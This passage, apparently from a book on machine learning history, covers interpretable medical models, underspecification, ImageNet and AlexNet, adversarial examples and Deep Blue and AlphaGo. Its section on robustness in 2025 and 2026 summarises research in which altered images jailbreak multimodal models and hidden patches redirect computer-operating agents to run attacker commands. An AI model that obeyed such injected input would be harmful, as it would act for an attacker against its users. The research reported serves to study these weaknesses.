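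It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but now anyone could see this on a graph and set the curve to zero. The graphs also showed other suspect patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier and more intensive care. Patients over 100 years old appeared to be at lower risk than 95-year-olds, probably because there were so few of them. The curve for heart rate had no data between 40 and 120, because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero.

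Even a readable model can mislead people if a variable has the wrong name. Caruana and colleagues call one variable "history of chest pain", but the 1997 list has pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If the hospitals recorded pleuritic pain, these patients may have had no earlier heart trouble and no special access to care, and their lower risk would need a different explanation.

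In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model ever trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. He gave examples but cited no survey, so the number is his impression.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues more generally that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

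Rudin denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables. Many models often fit such data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple. The pneumonia results support her, and so does a later study, *Using Data-Driven Rules to Predict Mortality in Severe Community Acquired Pneumonia* (Wu, Rosenfeld and Clermont, 2014), which reports that short learned rules predicted deaths better than the other machine-learning models tested. But Caruana's group and Wu's were both testing their own methods, which researchers tend to tune more carefully than rival ones.

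She also objects to keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it. The second model would give a false account of any case where it disagreed with the black box, and if it never disagreed, the black box would be unnecessary.

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a new network on the pneumonia records, then fitted an additive model to the network's outputs. Both had an AUC of 0.822, so the simpler copy predicted deaths just as well. But the copy's odds of death for a patient typically differed from the network's by a factor of about 1.4 (0.35 in log-odds). The copy was therefore a good summary of the network but an unreliable guide to its prediction for a particular patient.

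The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), replies that medicine often depends on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argues that careful tests of a system's accuracy and reliability protect patients better than a requirement that people can explain it. The asthma case shows how demanding such tests have to be. The network did well on thousands of held-out patients, but all of them had received the usual hospital care. Only a trial in which doctors acted on its predictions could have measured the harm.

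People can also make poor use of a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see its weights predicted its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The volunteers were not experts, whereas the pneumonia team discovered the asthma rule because it had doctors to ask.

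Rudin's argument is strongest for tables like the hospital records and harder to apply to photographs, where a single pixel means nothing on its own.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

If many models fit the data equally well, the test score cannot determine which one a developer gets. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

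The paper first shows the problem in a classic model of epidemics, which has no neural network. At the start of an outbreak, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient would infect per day and D is the length of the illness in days. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give growth of 0.2 a day. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be ill at the peak, and the second 15 per cent.

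The same team trained networks, including copies that differed only in their random starting weights, to predict kidney injury from hospital records. The networks scored similarly on ordinary test records, but their results varied more when the researchers altered the times in the records and the selection of laboratory tests, as might happen at a hospital with different routines.

A milder form of this had appeared in the pneumonia project. Cooper and colleagues found 53 patients whom at least one of five models had wrongly rated among the safest 40 per cent. All five models were wrong about only 7 of these patients, and for 21 of them only one model was wrong. Although the models had nearly equal error rates, the choice between them would have determined which patients were put at risk.

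The asthma rule differs from underspecification, where the test data cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. The rule was also true of the test patients, so the bad model scored better on them. Training several networks and comparing them would not have exposed the fault if they had all learned the same pattern.

### Newer comparisons on health records

Most medical studies since then have found little difference between regression and more complex methods. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. Machine learning performed better only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias.

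Deep networks are more useful when the input is a long medical history instead of a few dozen chosen variables. Waxler and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained networks with up to a billion parameters to predict the next event in the records of 118 million patients. On 78 tasks, such as predicting a diagnosis or the length of a hospital stay, these networks generally matched or outperformed models trained separately for each task.

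*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko et al., 2025) describes a much smaller network, trained on the records of about 400,000 people in Britain. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing single-disease models, so its main advantage is that one model covers so many diseases. The researchers tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its weights. When they examined how it made its predictions, they found that it had also learned biases in the British records.

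## Image recognition: features learned instead of designed

The pneumonia researchers could work with 46 variables because doctors and laboratories had already recorded each patient's condition as a list of findings. A photograph has no such list. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 brightness values, and no single value indicates whether the picture shows a cat. Until 2012 the best recognition systems computed features that people had designed. That year, a deep network that learned its own features won the field's main contest by a wide margin, but networks of this kind also made mistakes that their builders had not expected.

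### Why nobody could write the cat rule

People have tried to make computers see since at least 1966, according to Stanford Engineering. In *How we're teaching computers to understand pictures*, Li recalls that early programs described a cat mathematically as a round face, a chubby body, two pointy ears and a long tail. A curled-up cat doesn't fit this description. A programmer can add a rule for one, but then needs others for cats behind curtains and cats seen from above.

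The rule also contains words that the computer cannot apply. A doctor using MYCIN could tell it whether an organism was rod-shaped, but a vision program has to find a pointy ear in the picture without such help. It needs further rules for recognising ears, which are about as hard to write as the rule for cats. A rule about individual pixels, such as "IF the pixel in row 100, column 120 is dark", stops working when the cat moves slightly or someone switches on a lamp.

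Course notes from Seoul National University list lighting, cluttered backgrounds and variety within a category among the difficulties of image recognition. A program has to ignore every combination of these and still distinguish a cat from a dog. In a University of Washington lecture, Krishna and Kusupati (2023) contrast this with sorting a list of numbers, where a programmer can write down the steps. John Canny's 1986 edge detector could find outlines in a photograph, but nobody knew a reliable set of rules for recognizing a cat from those outlines.

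### Hand-designed descriptors

The most successful compromise was to design the features by hand and learn only how to weigh them. David Lowe's SIFT, short for scale-invariant feature transform, was the best-known design. It describes a small patch of the image in three steps:

1. At each pixel in a patch of 16 by 16, measure how strongly the brightness changes and in which direction.
2. Divide the patch into 16 cells. In each cell, add up the strength of the changes in each of eight directions.
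3. Put the 16 sets of eight totals in a row and rescale them.

The result is a descriptor of 128 numbers, which Lowe designed to hardly change when the brightness or contrast of the patch does. Making the whole patch brighter has little effect because the descriptor records only differences in brightness, and the rescaling cancels changes in contrast.

A photograph yields thousands of descriptors, so the next step was to pool them. A common method grouped the descriptors from many images into perhaps 1,000 typical patterns, then counted how often each pattern occurred in a new image. A linear classifier computed a weighted sum of these counts for each category, using weights fitted to labelled images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes several contest entries of this general type. The stronger entries replaced the counts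 with Fisher vectors, which also record how the descriptors differ from the typical patterns.

This is close to how a credit scorecard works, except that both the typical patterns and the weights came from data. The sorting ignored the labels, so it did not favour patterns that separate cats from dogs. The classifier could not use anything the descriptor discarded. Basic SIFT ignores colour, for example, so researchers who wanted colour had to design additional descriptors.

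### A convolutional network, layer by layer

A convolutional network also looks for small patterns everywhere in an image, but it learns which patterns to look for. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. A filter might have three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1. The network places this filter over a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products.

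If every row of the patch is 1, 1, 8, each row contributes −1 + 0 + 8 = 7, and the total is 21. A uniformly bright patch of 8s gives 0. A patch with rows of 8, 1, 1 gives −21, which the function max(0, z) turns into 0. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right.

The network applies the same filter at every position. On rows that read 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, the filter gives 0, 21, 21 and 0 at its four possible positions. A pooling step then keeps only the largest of several neighbouring results, here 21. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the results become 21, 21, 0 and 0, but the largest is still 21. Small movements of the object therefore have less effect on later layers.

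Filters in the second layer take the results of the first as their input. A filter that gives positive weights to a vertical edge and a horizontal edge beside it will respond to a corner. Each further layer covers a larger part of the image and can respond to more complicated patterns. Bengio and colleagues believe that deep networks succeed because they reuse simple features in many combinations.

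Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the network that won in 2012, now known as AlexNet. They describe its layers in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 |
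| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 |
| 6 and 7 | 4,096 units each, connected to every output of the layer before |
| 8 | 1,000 units, one per category, with a softmax |

The first layer has only about 35,000 filter weights, because each filter uses the same weights at every position. A layer with as many outputs but a separate weight for every connection to the image would need about 44 billion. People designed the filters to share weights on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in the others. They also chose the number and size of the filters, and training set their weights.

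### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began assembling in the late 2000s. They took the pictures from the web and paid people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to check them. An annual contest based on the collection used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each new photograph, and it made an error if the correct one was not among them. Random guessing would be wrong 99.5 per cent of the time.

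The Toronto team won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up, which used Fisher vectors, had 26.2 per cent. The Toronto team achieved its result by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of 15 million ImageNet pictures. With only the supplied images, five networks together had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, and a single network had 18.2 per cent. The fairest comparison is 16.4 against 26.2, because the runner-up also combined several classifiers. The teams in second, third and fourth place were within one percentage point of each other.

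*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning error rates for most years, and Russakovsky and colleagues give those for 2011 and 2013:

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% (15.3% with extra images) | Convolutional networks |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Convolutional networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Convolutional network |
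| 2015 | 3.57% | Convolutional network |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Convolutional network |

The usual figure for human error, about 5 per cent, came mainly from one person who had trained for the task, which includes distinguishing more than a hundred breeds of dog. The networks' lead after 2015 was therefore specific to this test and did not mean that they were better than people at recognising images in general.

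Bengio and colleagues credit the victory to the million labelled images and to the efficient use of graphics processors (GPUs), chips developed for video games that perform many simple calculations at once. All six teams in 2012 could train on the images, so the images alone cannot explain the victory, but a large network needed them. AlexNet had 60 million weights, while the 1.2 million labels, at 10 bits each, supplied only about 12 million bits of information. The network would still have memorised too much if the team had not varied the pictures with random crops, mirror images and slight changes of colour. The team also switched off half the units in two layers at random on each training example.

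Training took five to six days on two GPUs, and the network was too big for the memory of either one. On the 2010 test images, the full network had an error rate of 17.0 per cent. A version with half as many filters, trained on one GPU, had an error rate 1.2 points higher. The lowest published error rate with designed features was 25.7 per cent, so even the smaller network was clearly more accurate. The GPUs mattered mostly because they made it practical to train such a network.

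The result surprised many specialists. The Toronto team recalls that a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a learned network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. At the time, most vision researchers assumed a network would never learn to classify natural photographs from labelled examples alone. In the following year's contest, the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks.

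### What the learned filters respond to

AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters are small enough to view as pictures. Many respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle and spacing, and others to blobs of colour. Nobody had specified these filters, although engineers had been designing edge filters for decades and biologists had found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles.

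The team had split the network across two GPUs that exchanged data only at certain layers. In every training run, whatever the starting weights, the filters on one GPU became largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other became largely specific to it. The restricted connections caused this specialisation, though no one had designed the network to separate colour from shape.

Later layers are harder to interpret because their filters act on other filters' outputs. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus traced strong responses back to the pixels that caused them. They found corners in the second layer, textures in the third, and dog faces and wheels in later ones. In 2015 Jason Yosinski and colleagues found units that responded to human faces and to printed text, although neither was an ImageNet category. Nobody had aimed for these small abilities, but detecting faces and text presumably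 helped the network to recognise objects that often appear with them.

The 4,096 values in AlexNet's last hidden layer also give a useful measure of how similar two images are. When the Toronto team searched for the training images whose values were closest to those of a test image of an elephant, it found other elephants in different poses, even though the images had little in common pixel by pixel. Here too, training had required only the correct labels.

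### Adversarial inputs: many tiny changes

In late 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found they could make a network misclassify almost any picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. They made AlexNet label pictures of a school bus and other objects as an ostrich. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial inputs. Many of them also fooled networks with a different layout or different training images, so a fault in one network could not explain the errors.

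At first people suspected that deep networks were too irregular, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that researchers commonly thought of them as highly non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that the networks behave too much like a weighted sum.

Suppose a linear classifier takes an image with n = 150,528 values, and its weights have an average size of m = 0.01. An attacker changes every value by only ε = 0.007, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. All the changes then push the sum in the same direction, and it rises by:

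ε × m × n = 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

If the sum was −3, it becomes 7.5, and the logistic function raises the probability from 5 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only about 0.03, which is why ordinary camera noise is harmless. A scorecard with 12 questions is not open to this attack because it has too few inputs for tiny changes to add up.

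In a deep network, the attacker first has to find out which way to change each pixel. Backpropagation can calculate this, because it works for pixels as well as for weights. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the worst direction:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the pixels)

Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a photograph that GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, had labelled a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. They used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in pixel value in an 8-bit image. The network labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, although it still looked like the same panda to people.

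The same researchers attacked a plain logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Larger changes to the images, which still left the digits readable, raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. On all ten digits, the attack raised the error rate of a linear model to 99.9 per cent and that of a deep network to 89.4 per cent. Adversarial inputs therefore affect linear models as well as deep networks. People had not looked for them much in linear models, which recognised photographs too poorly for such errors to be startling.

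Depth does matter for the remedy, because a network with a hidden layer can in principle stay constant around each training image and still give different answers for different images, which a linear model cannot do. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed altered digits into the training data, the deep network's error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, although its average confidence when it did fail was still 81.4 per cent. Neither adding random noise to the training images nor averaging twelve networks helped much. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, their method of altering images needs only one backward pass, so it is fast enough to use on every image in a training set.

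The original deep network was also overconfident on random noise, finding a digit with more than 50 per cent confidence in 98 per cent of cases. A linear model did so in 60 per cent. A third type of model, which responds only to inputs close to its training examples, never did, but it was poor at recognising new digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues say that the linear explanation does not account for all the mistakes. It shows how small changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that depend on details people cannot see. The weakness also extends beyond images, since researchers have trained opponents that defeat strong Go programs.

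### Shortcut learning: backgrounds and textures

Networks also make many errors when nobody is trying to fool them. In 2018 Sara Beery and colleagues showed that a network could recognise cows in a meadow but miss them on a beach. Most photographs of cows include grass, so grass helps predict the label, and training does not distinguish between the animal and its surroundings. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" for relying on features that work on the usual test data but fail under other conditions, much as the asthma rule would have failed once a hospital acted on it.

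In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About a third of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other. The network had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two systems and 0.82 on images from a third. Networks could also tell almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place on patients. Ranking images from the first two systems by their source alone would have given an AUC of 0.86.

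Networks can also use texture as a shortcut. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two categories, they went by shape 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, did so 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then retrained it on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The figure rose to 81 per cent. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data, and convolutional networks can learn shape.

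A linear classifier on SIFT counts can also take shortcuts, because grass produces typical patterns. But its builders knew that it counted local patterns, so they could guess that it would depend on texture. Many people had assumed that deep networks recognised objects by shape, because their later layers could in principle represent shape.

### Are adversarial features real?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial inputs and shortcuts have a common cause. Images contain patterns that people cannot see but that really do predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy has every reason to use them, and an attacker can change them without changing anything visible. The experiment went as follows:

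1. Train a network on small pictures in ten categories.
2. Alter each training picture imperceptibly until the network assigns it to the next category on the list, so that a dog might count as a frog.
3. Label the altered picture with the new category. To people, the whole collection now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a second network from scratch on this collection only.
5. Test the second network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

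The second network classified 44 per cent of the ordinary pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. If the tiny, invisible alterations had been meaningless, it should have learned to call dogs frogs, so it must have learned something from them that also occurs in real frogs. This would explain why the same adversarial input fools different networks, since they would all have found the same predictive patterns.

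Critics accepted the result but disputed how widely it applies. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed adversarial inputs that fooled one network but from which a second network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial inputs merely exploit faults in the network. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues tested the invisible features on networks trained in other ways, for example to fill in missing parts of a picture. Those features were largely useless there, while features that people can see remained useful. This suggests that the invisible features help mainly with assigning labels. Neither criticism overturns the main finding that a network can be right for reasons no person could have noticed in the data.

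### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Networks have become much better at recognising images despite ordinary changes to them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web pictures and their captions. It labelled 76 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, the same share as an older network trained on ImageNet. But on sketches of the same categories, CLIP was right 60 per cent of the time and the older network 25 per cent. Later experiments indicated that most of this advantage came from the variety of the training pictures. Larger models also depend less on texture. A Google network with 22 billion weights, published in 2023, classified images by shape rather than texture 87 per cent of the time when the two conflicted.

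Learning from captions gave CLIP a new weakness, because text in a picture could mislead it. When OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7 per cent confidence. Newer models that combine images with text can also answer from general knowledge instead of from the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues tested leading models of that spring on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models counted correctly only 17 per cent of the time and usually gave the normal number.

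Attacks remain an open problem even for small pictures. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that was about 74 per cent accurate under a standard set of attacks, compared with 94 per cent on unaltered images. They estimated that more computing would slowly raise accuracy under attack to a ceiling of about 90 per cent. People would reach a similar ceiling, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object.

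Attackers can fool a commercial model without access to its weights. In March 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues altered images to fool several freely available models, then sent them to GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the models described the picture the researchers had chosen instead of the one people would see. In 2026 the same group reported success rates of 97 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to 100 per cent against GPT-5, but 30 per cent against Claude 4. The changes were larger than in the panda picture, and another language model judged whether each description matched the chosen picture closely enough to count as a success.

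A fooled classifier only outputs a wrong label, but fooling a model that can write text or operate a computer can do more harm. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that a single altered image could make a model that reads images and writes text comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In 2025, Lukas Aichberger and colleagues hid altered patches in pictures such as a desktop wallpaper. When an agent operating the computer took a screenshot, the patch could make the agent carry out the attacker's commands.

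## Chess and Go: Deep Blue, AlphaGo and their unexpected moves

Hand-written knowledge and learned features are easier to compare in chess and Go than on photographs or hospital records, because both games have exact rules and a definite result. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, judged positions by features that people had specified. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, judged them with deep neural networks. Both programs also searched possible continuations, and both played unexpected moves.

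### Minimax on three moves

A chess program needs a move that is good even against the best reply. Minimax search finds one by assuming that the program will always pick the highest score available and its opponent the lowest. Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. A scoring function rates the resulting positions, and higher numbers are better for the program:

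| Move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | −1 | skipped | skipped | at most −1 |
| C | 6 | 2 | skipped | at most 2 |

The opponent would answer A with the first reply, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B already gives −1, so B cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. C seems best until the second reply brings it down to 2. The program plays A after rating six positions instead of nine. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never leads to a worse move than rating all nine would.

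Pruning saves more work the deeper a program searches. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, leads to 35^12 or about 3.4 × 10^18 positions. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all. If a program always examined the best move first, pruning would leave about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion positions, which would take Deep Blue 18 seconds. Real programs order moves imperfectly, so the number of positions they examine falls between these two figures.

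### What people put into Deep Blue

No program can search most chess positions to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and estimate who is better. Deep Blue's evaluation function added up points for about 8,000 features, much like a credit scorecard. People had written and weighted most of these features by hand, and they covered the number of pieces, king safety, rook placement and much else. In slides for Hot Chips, a conference on computer chips, the designers said they aimed to include every evaluation term in the chess books, plus extra terms for every known weakness of computers. The finished machine had 480 special chess chips.

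One of these terms came from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who spent months playing against the machine and noting its weaknesses. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (New York Times, 1997) reports that he noticed Deep Blue always exchanged pawns too early when the exchange would open a line for a rook. Suppose the program gave a rook 0.3 points for standing on an open line and nothing for standing on one that could be opened later. Exchanging at once would gain 0.3 points, even if waiting was stronger. The team gave the rook credit before the line opened, which removed the incentive to exchange early.

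As with XCON, the specialist found the missing rule only after seeing the program make a mistake. Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, thought such knowledge mattered more than Deep Blue's speed. His team's much slower program, Fritz, found 80 per cent of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute and most of the rest in six to eight hours, but it never found about 1 per cent. The comparison supports Friedel on most of the moves, but it is weaker evidence for those that took hours, because the extra time helped make up for Fritz's lower speed.

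Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of Deep Blue's builders, attribute its success to its search chips and parallel hardware, as well as to its complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

### The bug in game 1

Kasparov won the first of the six games. On move 44, in a lost position, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1, which lost at once. Moving it to f5 would have prolonged the game.

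Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, explained the move in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). The program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second. "Due to a bug in the program, unfortunately, it had played a random move," he said. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, had already written about the bug in his 2002 book. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Hyatt at first dismissed the story but accepted it after another member quoted the relevant pages of Hsu's book. According to those quotations, the same bug had cost a smaller version of the machine a pawn in a training game. It involved how the program handled its clock, and Joe Hoane fixed it that night.

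Two members of the team attribute the move to a bug, and one of them did so in print only five years after the match. That attribution is well sourced, although neither of them explains exactly how the clock could cause a random move.

The popular story that the bug went on to mislead Kasparov has much weaker support. In a 2012 book, the statistician Nate Silver suggested that Kasparov took the game 1 move for a sign of very deep calculation and overestimated the machine for the rest of the match. Campbell told Foo that he thought something like this had happened but did not know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard relayed the answer that it was ridiculous. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) reports that Kasparov, in his own book, says he dismissed the move as the kind of inexplicable thing computers do when they are losing. Some press reports also blamed the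 bug for the wrong move. A *Wired* article reprinted by Chess Daily News quotes a grandmaster praising a refined defensive move and then says that a bug caused it, but this description fits the famous move of game 2, not the blunder of game 1.

### The quiet move in game 2

Deep Blue's famous move 37 was a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov without counterplay. He had expected the program to attack with its queen, as he thought any computer would, because the attack seemed to win a pawn. He came to suspect that a person had intervened.

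The move has an ordinary explanation, recorded in the machine's log. Deep Blue searched repeatedly, going one move deeper each time. On the ninth and tenth passes it ranked the queen move highest, with scores of 53 and 55. On the eleventh it found a better defence for Kasparov, and the queen move's score dropped to 32. The bishop move scored 37, so Deep Blue played it, after more than three minutes. No feature in its evaluation function specifically favoured the bishop move in that position. Years later, Hyatt ran his own program, Crafty, on the same position, and it also switched from the queen move to the bishop move within half a minute.

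The builders could not have found such a move at the board, since none of them played nearly as well as Kasparov. Deep Blue found it by working out the consequences of rules and weights they had supplied, as EURISKO's fleets had come from simulated battles. Deep Blue did not learn from its games during the match, and only people made changes to the program.

Even with its search, Deep Blue made a mistake later in game 2 that may have given Kasparov a chance to draw, but he resigned. Greengard says that Kasparov assumed a computer would never allow such a chance. Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½.

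### AlphaGo's networks

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 10^360 sequences, compared with about 10^123 for chess. Evaluating positions was the greater obstacle for Go programs. A chess program gets a rough estimate by counting pieces, but in Go a single stone may be worthless or decide the game, depending on stones far away, and nobody managed to write good rules for this.

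AlphaGo's policy network narrowed the choice of moves. It was a 13-layer convolutional network, much like those used for photographs, but it took the board as input and gave a probability for every legal move. DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained it on 30 million positions from games that people had played on an internet server. The network predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier programs.

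A copy of this network then played against older versions of itself. Training made all the moves it had chosen slightly more likely after a win and slightly less likely after a loss. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games. Without any search, it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 games for every move.

The value network estimated who would win from a given position. In the first attempt to train it, the network memorised games, because consecutive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games between copies of the stronger policy network and took only one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network did about as well on new positions as on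 the training positions.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Monte Carlo tree search combined the networks. AlphaGo built up a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, each of which went as follows:

1. From the current position, follow the most promising move at each step until the simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree.
2. Ask the policy network for the probabilities of the moves from there.
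3. Rate the position twice. The value network gives one estimate, and a fast, crude policy plays the game out to the end for the other. AlphaGo averaged the two.
4. Pass the result back up the tree, so that every move on the path updates its average result and its number of visits.

The "most promising" move has the highest sum Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the policy network and N is the number of earlier visits to it.

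Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.40 and an average of 0.10 after nine visits, so its sum is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. Move B has a probability of 0.10 and no visits, so its sum is 0.10, and the search follows A. Ten visits later, A's average has fallen to 0.05 and its sum to 0.07, so the search tries B. If B's first result is 0.30, its sum rises to 0.35 and it gets the next visits too. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

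People designed this procedure, which used the networks' judgements. Oddly, the weaker policy network, which imitated people, worked better inside the search than the stronger one, which had improved by playing itself. Silver and colleagues suppose this was because people consider a variety of good moves, whereas the stronger network concentrated on one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol still expected to win by a landslide, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, but he lost 4–1.

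### Move 37 and move 78

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Hassabis (2017), in *Demis Hassabis reviews “Deep Thinking”*, calls this a break with centuries of Go wisdom, because players had avoided that line so early in the game. He runs DeepMind, so he is not a neutral judge. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says no experienced person would have played it.

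AlphaGo's policy network put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. This was an estimate based on the games the network had trained on, not a count of how often professionals choose such moves. Still, it indicates that imitation cannot explain the move. A probability of 0.0001 produces a tiny bonus in the search formula, so the search would normally visit the move very little. The bonus grows with the total number of simulations, so even unlikely moves get tried, but only good results could then keep the search returning to them. Bailey concludes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high Q, the search's estimate of a move's value.

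Move 37 was therefore surprising partly for the same reason as Deep Blue's bishop move: in both cases, search changed the program's initial assessment. But Deep Blue's builders could trace its choice back to scores whose terms they had written. AlphaGo's good results depended on a value network, and nobody could list the features it had learned to detect.

In game 4 Lee played move 78, which also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. AlphaGo had been ahead. Hassabis reported at the time that AlphaGo's mistake came on move 79, when its value network still estimated about a 70 per cent chance of winning, and that this estimate fell sharply around move 87. The program then made several moves that even amateurs could see were pointless, and eventually resigned.

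AlphaGo probably made the first mistake because it had barely searched a reply that it rated so improbable. It made the pointless moves because it maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. When every sensible continuation seemed to lose, a move that would work only if Lee overlooked an obvious answer could be rated slightly higher. Hoane had corrected the code behind Deep Blue's random move in one night, but AlphaGo had no faulty line of code to correct. Three months later, a member of AlphaGo's team said that a newer version handled the position properly.

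### AlphaZero and the four grandmasters

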